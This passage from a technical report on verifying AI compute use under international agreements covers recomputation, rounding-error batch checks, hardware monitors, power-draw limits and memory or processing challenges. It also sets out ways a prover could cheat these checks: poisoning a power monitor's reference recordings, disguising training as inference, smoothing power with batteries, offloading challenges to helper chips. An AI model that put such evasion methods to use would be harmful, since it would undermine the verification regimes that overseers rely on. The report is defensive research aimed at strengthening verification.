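Even if random checks show that less than 1% of the records are false, those records could contain far more than 1% of the declared operations if they are unusually long. The verifier can correct for this by picking each record with probability proportional to its declared number of operations. The 1% limit then applies to operations, which are what resource accounting counts.

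Accounting can strengthen recomputation in return. A prover may need a lot of computation to forge a convincing training record, and would have little to spare if its declared work accounted for nearly all of the hardware's capacity.

### What rounding errors reveal about the load

The bandwidth column depends on the batch size, because the server reads the weights once per batch. In the example, a prover that handled 2,048 requests at a time would use only 27% of the bandwidth. If it declared batches of 256, it would appear to use 82%, and it could use the difference, more than half of the server's bandwidth, for covert work. The verifier therefore needs to check the declared batch size.

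Rounding errors make this possible. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the software chooses the order partly by the shape of the data, which depends on the batch size. The last digits of the result therefore depend on the batch size, the type of chip and the software version.

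*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* tested this with two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, mostly on texts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to whole numbers, whose results varied because a software routine let parallel calculations add to the same total in whatever order they finished.

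Changing the batch size usually changed the results for a request. During text generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same result, though less often as the text grew longer. When the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference. The method can therefore check the load much better during generation than during the processing of long prompts.

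The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result. The verifier can therefore use the rounding errors in one request's result to learn how many others ran beside it, but not what they were. The verifier can still check that number against the prover's records. If the rounding errors fit a batch of 256 and the prover has records for only 200 requests, records for 56 are missing.

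The paper also describes an emulator that reproduces the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so the verifier doesn't need the same AI chips. For the feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of each model layer, the emulator matched every bit of the output from four types of NVIDIA chip (A100, L40, L40S and H100). In a test of the more complicated attention block with 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million values. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion weights.

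Checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. About three server processors could do this in a day, or about 30 if emulation multiplies the work by ten, which the paper treats as the minimum increase. Checking that many requests gives a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records.

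Several limits remain:

- The tests covered only NVIDIA chips, though other researchers have measured AMD's rounding in a similar way.
- They covered inference but not training, where more routines add numbers in an unpredictable order. Predictable alternatives exist, and some developers of leading models already prefer them.
- The emulator handles dense models, whereas most leading models activate only some of their weights for each token. Nearly all the models of this type in the tests gave repeatable results on real chips, so the emulator could probably cover them too.
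- Some newer software, including DeepSeek's for its V4 models, gives the same result for every batch size, which removes the trace that the verifier needs.

An agreement could address software like DeepSeek's by requiring routines whose results depend on the batch size. Operators might object, because results that don't change with the load make their own testing easier.

### Who takes the readings?

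Even if the verifier recomputes the declared work, it still needs to know how busy the hardware really was. Each possible source of that information requires the verifier to trust something different.

| Source of the readings | What it can measure | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own counters | Operations, memory traffic, traffic between chips | The chip, its firmware and the software that reports the numbers |
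| A monitor on the chip's data path | Data entering and leaving, and operations if it can check them | The monitor's design and manufacture, and the sealed case around it |
| A monitor under the HBM | Memory traffic and memory contents | The monitor and the companies that build it into the memory |
| Taps and meters outside the server | Network traffic, power, active chip-hours | The devices, their seals, and the absence of hidden cables |

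The chip's own counters are the cheapest and most detailed source of data, but the prover controls everything between the counter and the verifier. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that trustworthy readings would require tamper-resistant connections and verified monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet. Waiting for secure chips could also be expensive, since Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Counters may be good enough for a domestic auditor who can inspect the company's software and question its staff. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) gives the chip timed tasks instead of relying on its counters.

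Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A small, open-source processor would monitor the AI chip from inside a case that either reveals tampering or disables the chip when someone breaks in. In their strongest design, all data and instructions pass through this monitor before reaching the chip. The monitor could recompute random parts of the chip's work instead of relying on the chip's counters.

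Such monitors could also count the operations behind a model trained on many chips. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each monitor kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each monitor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, these counts would take up only about 30 MB.

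A cheater could split one large training run into several and pass the half-trained model from each run to the next, disguised as ordinary data. To prevent this, the monitors could hold back large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had approved it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months between runs, reaching 10^27 operations would take at least 30 months.

FlexHEG has two main weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably break into the best sealed cases available today, though they don't know what it would cost per chip. They also estimate that new chips with the monitor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in advanced AI development. A replacement network card would be quicker to install but would monitor less of the data, because an H100 exchanges about 3 TB per second with its memory and only 128 GB per second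 with the wider network. The card could request direct reads of the HBM, but the requests would pass through components that the prover controls and could fake.

In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes moving the monitor to a small chip underneath the HBM. There it could observe memory traffic without relying on the main processor, and several makers' AI chips could use the same design because they share the HBM standard. The monitor would directly measure the values in the bandwidth and volume columns. It would reveal less about the arithmetic column, since a processor can do many operations on data it has already fetched. The verifier would have to trust the few companies that make HBM, or be able to inspect their products.

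Equipment outside the server works with existing chips, and the verifier doesn't have to trust those chips. But the verifier has to infer what happened inside the server from external measurements, and make sure that nothing, such as an unmetered generator, bypasses the equipment. It also has to decide how closely to measure. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Precise readings for each AI chip might require thousands of new parts, one between each chip and its power supply.

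## Can power measurements reveal undeclared computation?

A power meter alone can't rule out large amounts of hidden work. For one NVIDIA A100 chip, covert work equal to 116% of what the chip could do by running declared work nonstop could go undetected. Further checks and assumptions could lower this figure to about 6%, but one of them requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet measure reliably from outside.

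Both figures come from *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham. They chose power because every operation uses energy, and a meter on the supply cable can measure that energy without relying on the chip's own counters.

### Why one reading fits many workloads

A chip's power draw has two parts. Overhead is what the chip draws even when it does no work, and the rest goes into operations:

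power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation depends on four things that the prover controls and a meter doesn't record, so the verifier can't calculate the number of operations by subtracting the overhead from the measured energy and dividing by a fixed energy per operation. The researchers measured three of the four on an A100.

| What the prover can vary | Why it changes the energy per operation | Highest cost relative to lowest |
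|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers use more circuitry | 13.5 times |
| Data values | Circuits use energy mainly when bits flip | 1.88 times |
| Memory use | Fetching data from further away costs more | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | about 1.5 times (estimated) |

Clock speed affects the energy per operation only indirectly, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage. At a fixed voltage, a chip that runs twice as fast does twice as many operations for twice the power. Memory use made little difference in these tests because the task did a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It would probably matter more in tasks limited by memory access.

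The chip multiplied large matrices in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The combination that used the least energy, 8-bit zeros, took 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The one that used the most, 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible, took 19.5. A verifier who knows only that a chip used 100 joules for computing therefore can't tell whether it did 5 trillion operations or 127 trillion.

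Recomputation can narrow this range by confirming the format of the declared work. For 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The verifier still doesn't know the format of the covert work.

### How much work can hide behind a normal reading?

Suppose the declared work uses 42% of an A100's capacity for one second, which is about 131 trillion 16-bit operations. An honest prover might need 288 joules for this work, so the verifier has to accept a reading that high. If a cheater can do the same work with 145 joules, it has 143 joules left for undeclared work. It can gain another 41 joules by keeping overhead as low as possible, because the verifier has to allow for higher overhead.

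The least energy-intensive covert operations use 0.51 picojoules each, so the spare 184 joules are enough for about 361 trillion of them. The chip can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it also has time for about 361 trillion in the remaining 58% of the second. That is 116% of the 312 trillion 16-bit operations it could do in a full second.

The general formula uses these quantities:

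| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁, *e*₂ | Lowest and highest energy per declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules |
| *c* | Lowest energy per covert operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| *w* | Highest minus lowest overhead power | 41.2 watts |
| *F* | Peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations per second |
| γ | Peak speed in the covert format divided by *F* | 2 |
| *h* | Declared work as a share of capacity | the prover chooses |
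| β | Most covert work the verifier can't rule out, as a share of capacity | the result |

Capacity means the operations the chip could do in the declared format over the whole period, or *F* × *T* for a period of length *T*. If the prover declares *D* operations and secretly does *X* more, the reading looks normal as long as

*cX* ≤ (*e*₂ − *e*₁)*D* + *wT*

Dividing both sides by *cFT* turns this into a limit on covert work as a share of capacity:

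*X* / (*FT*) ≤ *sh* + *b*

where

*s* = (*e*₂ − *e*₁) / *c* = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

*b* = *w* / (*cF*) = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

(The trillions in *F* cancel the trillionths in *c*.) The declared work leaves a share 1 − *h* of the time free, and covert work runs γ times as fast, so it must also stay below (1 − *h*)γ. The smaller limit applies:

β(*h*) = min[*sh* + *b*, (1 − *h*)γ]

The energy limit rises with *h*, because more declared work provides more cover. The time limit falls, because more declared work leaves less time. The worst case is where they meet, at *h* = (γ − *b*) / (*s* + γ) ≈ 0.42, which gives

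β = γ(*s* + *b*) / (*s* + γ) = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

When the declared work takes up more than 42% of capacity, the time limit is the tighter one, and the verifier learns nothing from the meter that it couldn't learn by subtracting the declared work from the chip's capacity. The meter is much more useful for a chip that the prover claims is idle, because it lowers the limit on covert work from 200% of capacity to 26%.

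### Where the measurements came from

The researchers took 25 readings of an idle A100 in five states to find the range of overhead power. The lowest reading was 62.9 watts, before any program had prepared the chip for work, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after a heavy task. Allowing 5% for measurement error at each end widened the range to 41.2 watts.

To measure the energy used by covert work, they ran the same 16-bit task for the first 30% of each ten-second period, then added different amounts of covert work and left the chip idle for the rest. Each added operation used an extra 0.53 picojoules for 8-bit numbers and 0.77 for 16-bit ones. The formula uses slightly lower values, 0.51 and 0.76, to allow for statistical error. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have overstated the energy used by covert work, because the total includes energy that the chip uses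 anyway.

The worst case assumes that the cheater can combine the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive covert work, which may be impossible. It also assumes the chip's published peak speeds. At the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, the worst-case figure would be 0.91 instead of 1.16. The researchers also matched the energy use of a cheating run to that of an honest one, and found that covert work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity can go undetected.

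### From 1.16 down to 0.059

The researchers then calculated how much additional checks and assumptions would lower the worst case. Each row of the table also includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added check or assumption | Worst case | Can a verifier rely on it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 | Only as far as recomputation can confirm it |
| Verifier observes clock speed and memory use | no figure | No |
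| Verifier reruns the declared work and measures its energy | 0.34 | No, because it needs the clock speed |
| Covert work costs as much energy as part of a real AI model | 0.071 | It is an assumption about the cheater's aims |
| Chip is in use for the whole period | 0.059 | It is an assumption about how the cheater works |

If the verifier reruns the declared work on its own chip, it can measure the energy the work needs and no longer has to allow for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. It only has to allow for differences between its chip and the prover's. The researchers assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which gives a worst case of 0.34. Measurements on three more A100s agreed within 2–3%, which would lower the worst case to about 0.3. If the verifier used another manufacturer's chips and the difference were 0.2 picojoules, the worst case would be about 0.54.

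The rerun helps little unless the verifier knows the prover's clock speed. Suppose the verifier's chip runs at a high voltage and uses 1.8 picojoules per operation. If the prover slows its own chip and lowers the voltage, it might use only 1.2 picojoules per operation. The 0.6 picojoules saved on each declared operation would be enough to power more than one covert operation. The researchers estimate that the worst case would stay at about 1, hardly better than without the rerun.

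A verifier could learn the clock speed if the chip signed trustworthy reports of it, if the facility had to keep it fixed, or if a sensor could measure it from outside. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* concludes that none of these methods is ready for use. The researchers give no figure for this step because they could not vary the clock speed.

**Assuming that the covert work is useful** lowers the worst case from 0.34 to 0.071 when the rerun is already in place. The covert operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros by zeros, which is useless to a cheater. A more realistic test ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on data from real text, with the weights converted to 8-bit numbers. This took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros.

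This assumption is reasonable, but the measurement covers only two versions of one layer, and other useful work might use less power. It does not depend on the rerun. By the same formula, it would lower the starting figure from 1.16 to about 0.40 at the clock speeds tested.

The verifier could instead assume that covert work uses 16-bit numbers. The researchers argue that secretly training a leading model would almost certainly require them, because 8-bit whole numbers are not good enough. This assumption would lower the starting figure to 0.66, or 0.23 with the rerun.

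In the worst case, declared and covert work together keep the chip in use for the whole period, so its overhead can't be as low as when no program is using it. Leaving out readings taken when no program is using the chip narrows the overhead range to 31.3 watts and gives a worst case of 0.059. Most of that figure comes from uncertainty about the overhead. If the verifier had a trusted way to read the overhead directly, the worst case would fall to about 0.03.

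Even if every chip in a fleet reached 5.9%, the verifier would just miss the target of accounting for more than 95% of computation.

### How far do the results carry over?

All the energy measurements come from one chip model, NVIDIA's A100, introduced in 2020. The formula applies to other chips, but each needs its own measurements.

The researchers measured energy with a counter on the chip rather than an outside meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter, so they used the 5% error figure for older chips. An outside meter may also record power-supply losses and the energy used for cooling, which would make the overhead more uncertain.

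The starting figure of 1.16 may be too low for a prover that controls the clock speed. The computing centre did not let the researchers set the clock speed, which stayed within about 3% during the main tests. If a lower voltage cut the minimum energy needed for both declared and covert work by a third, the formula would give about 1.5. It could never give more than 2, because the covert work still has to fit on the chip.

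There is also no formula yet for a whole data centre. The prover can spread the declared work over its chips and number formats in many ways, and a shared meter shows only the total.

### Could an antenna or a heat sensor help?

A circuit that switches two billion times a second gives off radio waves at that frequency, so an antenna beside the rack might reveal the clock speed. The verifier could then look up the voltage for that speed. Attackers have already exploited such signals. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, by Maia, Xiao and colleagues, showed that the magnetic field near a chip was enough to work out the structure of the model it was running. Xiao, Feng and colleagues did the same from several metres away, even through walls.

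Reading the clock speed may be harder. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) picked up signals from an NVIDIA RTX 4090 gaming card from one metre away, through glass, but the chip's memory gave off a much stronger signal than its main clock. Under heavy load, monitoring software reported a clock speed of 2,865 MHz, but the antenna picked up almost nothing at that frequency. It still picked up a signal at the card's standard 2,565 MHz, so a verifier who trusted the antenna could have got the clock speed wrong.

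A rack holds dozens of chips with similar clock speeds, which would make their signals harder to separate. Metal shielding would block these signals, so the agreement would have to allow an antenna inside any shielding. Such an antenna could conflict with the prover's need to keep model weights and other secrets from leaking by radio.

A heat sensor would add little to a power meter's estimate of the number of operations, because nearly all the electricity a chip draws becomes heat. It could still show that a chip was drawing power that bypassed the meter. Temperature readings might also help the verifier estimate how efficiently a chip is running. Baker and colleagues cite a 1–2% variation in speed with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3.

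### What changes in power use can reveal

The formula uses only the total energy, but the way power rises and falls can show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), a sensor around the power cables of an H200 chip took ten million readings per second. From five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

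Training stood out mainly because the chip's power dips briefly when it updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to disguise training as inference, which slowed training by 28–69%. The most effective method updated only a small set of added weights and ran ordinary inference between updates. A classifier not trained on this method detected it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. A rule that checked for the dip raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

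Kimpson's monitor compared an H200 chip's current with recordings of permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 hidden training episodes in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used a single chip and a small model with 168 million weights.

A prover could make this monitor miss disguised training by corrupting a small part of the recordings that set its alarm threshold. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the original 340, about 5% of the new total, made it miss one disguised run completely. It still flagged nearly all undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

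*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether a single meter for a whole data centre could detect a large training run. The chips in a run calculate together and then exchange results, so their power rises and falls about once a second. The detector follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. It found at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%, provided the meter took at least two readings per second.

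The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step. One version hid 13% of runs for a whole day. In a small test, however, training this way took 93% more computation to produce an equally good model, so a cheater would get only about half as much training out of the hidden capacity.

The detector can't measure how much training took place, so it can supplement the energy limit but not replace it. The simulated runs used at least a fifth of the facility's AI power, and a run that used only a few percent would be harder to find. Some ordinary inference has a power rhythm similar to that of training and could cause false alarms. A prover could smooth out its power use with batteries, which some data centres may install anyway to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, or one on the batteries, since the batteries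 would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

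## Can idle memory and processors be kept occupied by challenges?

A verifier can probably keep spare memory full with modest overhead. Keeping spare processors busy also has acceptable overhead, but it is hard to combine with normal service. Nobody has yet demonstrated either against a determined cheater.

Resource accounting estimates how much capacity is spare, whereas challenges are meant to fill it. The verifier sets tasks that use the memory and processing time the declared work doesn't need, so covert work would make the answers late or wrong. The aim is to catch the kind of cheating Kimpson staged, where training runs on a chip that is also serving declared requests.

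A wipe, which relies on a proof of secure erasure, fills the memory once and then frees it, so the prover can start new covert work a second later. Challenges have to continue for as long as the rules apply, while the machine keeps serving customers.

Memory is easier to police with challenges than computation is. If a test arrives without warning, a cheater can pause its covert calculation and lose only the time the test takes, but it still has to store its half-trained model somewhere. Surprise tests can therefore be enough for memory, whereas computing tasks have to run almost all the time.

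### Four tests on GPUs

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared, Ganji and two colleagues, tested four kinds of challenge on two NVIDIA chips, the small T4 and the much faster H100.

| Challenge | What the chip has to do | What it occupies | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel puzzle | Try inputs to a memory-hungry hash function until one result falls below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 |
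| Delay function | Square a large number over and over, where each step needs the previous result | General-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices until a result meets a target | Tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | H100 |
| Residency test | Hash 60 GB of random data stored in HBM | HBM | H100 |

The researchers then ran language models on the same chips. On the T4, a model using about 2 GB of memory moderately delayed the parallel puzzles, and one using 9 GB delayed them more. How much the delay functions slowed depended on how heavily each model used the general-purpose cores. On the H100, larger models delayed the matrix puzzle more.

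The parallel puzzle is a poor stopwatch because solving it is a matter of luck. If the average solving time is τ, the probability that a puzzle takes longer than *t* is

P(*T* > *t*) = e^(−*t*/τ)

Times with this distribution vary so widely that one slow answer means almost nothing, so the verifier has to average many. Suppose covert work slows the answers by 5%. To detect this 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the verifier needs about

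*n* = (1.645 × (1 + 1.05) / 0.05)² ≈ 4,500 puzzles

At one puzzle per second, this takes an hour and a quarter, and the declared load would have to stay steady throughout. Delay functions have much more predictable run times, but they leave the tensor cores free to do matrix multiplication, which accounts for over 90% of a language model's arithmetic.

The matrix puzzle occupies the right circuits, and the verifier can check the answers with little computation. To test whether *C* is really the product of *A* and *B*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which avoids multiplying the two matrices. A wrong product passes one check with a probability of at most 1/2, and five checks with a probability of at most 1/32. For the matrices in the experiment, which had 32,768 rows and columns, five checks take about 1/2,200 as much work as the multiplication.

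In the residency test, the verifier loads the random data in advance. At an unpredictable moment within the next two minutes, it sends fresh random numbers, and the chip has to hash them together with the stored data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of HBM. Running a 72-billion-weight model on the chip pushed part of the data out of HBM, and the answers came late. An operator could keep the data in HBM, but then the model would run much more slowly.

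The published delay is for moving all 60 GB. If the delay is proportional to the amount moved, hiding 1 GB would add only about 6 milliseconds. The researchers did not test whether a verifier could notice that. They set no thresholds, give no rates of false alarms or missed cheating, and describe the tests as indicators rather than proofs.

The researchers also consider a cheater that sends the task to another machine. The test can include a calculation whose rounding errors identify the chip model, but an identical chip in the next server would still pass. They accept this weakness, but it is serious in a data centre with thousands of identical chips.

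A more basic limitation is that a late answer shows that a chip is busy but not what it is doing. The competing load in these experiments was ordinary inference, which an inference-only agreement would allow. A verifier would have to predict how much the declared work should delay each answer and look for any extra delay, which is a form of resource accounting based on response times instead of power use.

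### Proving that nothing else is running

Monitoring is simpler if the machine should be doing nothing at all. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, starts from this case. It defines a memory exhaustion protocol as an exchange between prover and verifier over a set period, during which the prover may run one permitted computation. A good protocol meets three conditions:

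- If the prover runs anything else, apart from small tasks that need very little memory, the verifier reports it with a probability of at least 99%.
- The verifier never reports an honest prover.
- The protocol at most doubles the time and memory that the permitted computation needs, apart from a fixed start-up cost.

The note describes the first condition as too strict, because it might prevent the prover from seeing the intermediate results of a permitted model, but offers no better definition.

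In the simplest protocol, the verifier fills 99% of the memory with random bits and asks for them back at the end. Until then, a cheater can compute in the remaining 1%. It can also use the filled part if it restores the random bits in time, for example by adding its own numbers to them and subtracting those numbers later. Computer scientists call this catalytic computation, and the author expects it to be of little use to a cheater.

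The second protocol saves traffic by sending a short seed, which the machine expands into a fill using a deliberately slow function. The verifier then sends a stream of new seeds. The machine quickly expands each one into a string as long as the fill, counts the positions where both strings have a 1, and answers 0 if the count is even or 1 if it is odd. With a fill of 1011 and a challenge of 0111, both strings have a 1 in the third and fourth positions, so the answer is 0. A machine that has lost the last bit of the fill can't tell whether the count is one or two.

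Each answer depends on the whole memory, whereas a question in a proof of erasure usually concerns one location. A cheater missing a large part of the fill can only guess, and its chance of guessing 20 answers correctly is about one in a million. Recomputing the missing part would take too long, because the verifier allows only twice the time an honest machine needs.

The deadline also has to be too short for a cheater to fetch the missing part from disk. The note's rounded figures for an H100 are 100 GB of HBM, read at about 3,000 GB per second, and 10 GB per second between disk and GPU. Reading the whole fill takes about 32 milliseconds. If the machine did nothing else, the deadline, set at twice the honest time, would be 64 milliseconds, and a cheater could fetch only 0.6 GB from disk. But the machine also has to calculate about three billion hashes to expand each challenge. If this raised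 the honest time to one second, the deadline would be two seconds and the cheater could fetch 20 GB, a fifth of the memory.

A helper can do even better, because the count can be split. If the server's CPU holds part of the fill, it can count its own share and send the GPU a single bit. The author calls the prospects of preventing this "fairly dicey" and suggests replacing the count with a matrix multiplication, which CPUs do much more slowly. That would not stop a neighbouring GPU from helping. The author recognises that systems with several GPUs matter but doesn't analyse them. The verifier would presumably have to challenge all the connected GPUs at once, just as it has to wipe them all at once.

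### Allowing one computation and no other

The protocol for an idle machine can't simply run beside a permitted model, because the model needs the memory. The model's own data can't be used to fill the memory without preparation either, because a cheater might compress it to free up space.

The note's solution is to scramble the memory with a secret key, block by block, so that even a memory full of zeros looks random. The verifier also sends a program that unscrambles a small piece of memory, performs one step of the permitted computation and scrambles the result. The prover can run this program but can't extract the key, so it can neither compress the data nor use it for anything else. At the end, the prover returns the memory's contents, perhaps with a short proof that every step was correct.

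Hiding a key inside a program that someone else can run requires program obfuscation. The strongest form is impossible in general, and a weaker form might be enough but would add an enormous amount of computation. The protocol's security is also a conjecture, and the author warns that the analysis may be wrong and that the note probably contains major errors. A version limited to matrix multiplication and a few other operations might need less computation, but nobody has designed one.

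The author doubts that the problem needs cryptography. The two states could put their GPUs in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would together set up each machine to run an agreed model. The verifier could just check that idle machines are switched off.

The second suggestion is hard to dispute. The first is less convincing, because states may refuse to move their most valuable hardware abroad, and two technicians can't see whether someone has tampered with a chip. But joint set-up could happen under guard in the prover's own data centres, and would at least make ordinary software cheating much harder. The author suggests researchers should first list the properties that states would want to verify, and then ask whether any of them needs a software protocol.

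### Where the timer has to sit

For years, engineers have used timed tasks to check that a device is running the right software. The table compares three such schemes, as Cankaya describes them, with the 60 GB residency test.

| Scheme | How it exposes extra data or software | Where the timer sits |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-printing | Fills a phone's free memory, so that malware has to use the slower flash storage | Preferably on the phone's SIM card |
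| SAGE | Runs a checksum that occupies all of a GPU's processing units and registers | In a protected area of the same server's CPU |
| MULTIPASS | Sets a calculation that leaves no room in the chip's own memory | On a trusted microcontroller with a dedicated link |
| Residency test | Hashes 60 GB that should be in HBM | Possibly outside the server, over an ordinary network |

How close the timer must be to the prover's chips depends on the size of the delay it has to detect. Fetching tens of gigabytes from the wrong memory takes hundreds of milliseconds, which is easy to notice over a network. MULTIPASS has to detect much smaller delays, so it requires a link whose timing varies by less than a microsecond. A verifier who wants to find small amounts of hidden data therefore has to install more equipment, closer to the chips.

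SAGE is the older scheme closest to the AI setting, but its timer is part of the prover's CPU. SAGE relies on Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment that researchers have broken repeatedly.

Cankaya's draft of June 2026 also lists a paper on "computational accounting" as forthcoming, but it doesn't seem to have come out by early December 2026, at least under that name. Despite the name, the method is closer to a memory challenge than to resource accounting. The verifier fills all the DRAM, HBM and caches with its own data, then asks for the data at random positions under a deadline, using a timer outside the server on the network. Filling the caches would go further than Amodo Design's wipe, but timing the answers over a network would make small delays harder to detect.

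### Can useful work serve as the challenge?

Puzzles waste computation, so it would be better if a chip's normal work could prove that the chip was busy. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, present a way to do this. They designed it for cryptocurrencies, where computers called miners earn coins by proving that they have done a lot of computation. The miner, or here the prover, wants to multiply two matrices *A* and *B* anyway:

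1. The prover receives a fresh random seed, so it can't do the work in advance.
2. It hashes the seed together with *A* and *B* to produce two noise matrices, *E* and *F*, and multiplies *A* + *E* by *B* + *F*.
3. It hashes the intermediate results of this multiplication. Any hash below a target counts as a winning ticket.
4. It removes the noise to get the product it wanted: *AB* = (*A* + *E*)(*B* + *F*) − *AF* − *E*(*B* + *F*).

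Removing completely random noise would require two more full multiplications, tripling the work. Each noise matrix is therefore the product of two much narrower matrices, so *AF* and *E*(*B* + *F*) need little computation. If *A* and *B* have 32,768 rows and columns and the narrow matrices are 128 numbers wide, removing the noise adds less than 2% to the work.

Noise that takes little compute would let a cheater set *A* and *B* to all zeros, leaving only *E* times *F*, and find that product by a shortcut. To prevent this, the tickets come from the intermediate results, which the shortcut doesn't produce. Each one depends on the product of two small random blocks.

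Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in a later paper with the same title, define the guarantee precisely. If an honest run takes time *t* and wins with probability ε, a cheater that spends only time *t*′ must win with a probability below

*C* × (*t*′/*t*) × ε

for some constant *C* (apart from a negligible chance of guessing). The number of winning tickets therefore gives a minimum for the work done. How good a minimum depends on *C*. If it were 2, a cheater could earn the same tickets with half the work. Komargodski and Weinstein conjecture that no cheater can gain a significant advantage, but they have not proved it.

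The scheme sets no upper limit on other work. If the tickets account for 60% of a fleet's capacity, the other 40% may have been idle or may have run covert work. Even the 60% may be covert work. The prover chooses the matrices, and training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a secret training run could earn tickets. The tickets would be useful only if they covered nearly all of a known capacity and recomputation confirmed that the matrices came from declared work.

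Hardware can prove that it has done the required computation without doing anything useful, as Pearl shows. Pearl is a cryptocurrency based on this scheme, marketed as a way to run AI models and earn coins with the same computation. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) estimates that the network occupied the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs and did no useful AI work. Pearl's checks accept random matrices, and the most popular mining program appears to contain no code for running AI models. The estimate extrapolates from one group of miners with about 21% of the network's computing power, and searching a program's text can miss hidden code. But miners have a clear incentive to skip the useful work, since Basu estimates that also running a model would slow mining by 10–30%.

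In Basu's tests, the mining program kept the chips' processors 95–100% busy but used less than 4 GB of memory, so a proof of work can leave nearly all of a chip's memory free for a covert model. Basu also earned tickets on both an AMD and an NVIDIA chip, and ran the calculation on ordinary CPUs and an Apple computer. A prover could therefore earn tickets on undeclared machines while its declared chips did something else.

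### What would it cost to leave nothing spare?

The electricity for the puzzles would cost little compared with the hardware. Basu puts Pearl's consumption at about 112 megawatts, or 350 watts per GPU. At that rate, a fleet of 200,000 chips that spent half its capacity on puzzles would use about 35 megawatts for them. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost roughly $31 million a year, or 0.5% of the fleet's price at $30,000 per chip. Cankaya expects states and companies to accept verification equipment that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

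Interference with normal service is the larger drawback. In a ten-minute trial with language models running continuously, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* found that the three computing challenges raised power use, took up memory and noticeably reduced the number of tokens produced. The chip could skip the challenges whenever a customer's request arrived, but a cheater could then skip them too and falsely claim to be serving customers. The verifier would have to check the declared load at every moment to know how many challenges to expect.

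The residency test barely affected power use or speed, because the data sits in memory between questions. But the data takes up space. A 60 GB fill on an 80 GB H100 leaves room for a model with at most 10 billion weights at two bytes each, so the verifier should fill only the memory that the declared service doesn't need. In the earlier eight-chip server example, the service left 458 GB free, enough to train a model with about 29 billion weights. If random data filled all but 32 GB of that, the limit would fall to about 2 billion.

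The amount of free memory changes as requests come and go, so the server would have to discard some of the data filling it at busy times and reload that data later. A 400-gigabit-per-second link can deliver 100 GB in two seconds, which is fast enough to follow changes over minutes but not from one request to the next. The verifier would therefore have to allow some memory to go unfilled, and a cheater could use that memory.

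The operator could also fill the idle capacity with customers' requests. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls this proof of work or memory, with resource accounting to confirm that the declared requests nearly fill the servers. Its author first saw "lots of snags" but later judged the memory version probably workable. Serving real requests wastes nothing, but few services have enough demand to keep every server full at night.

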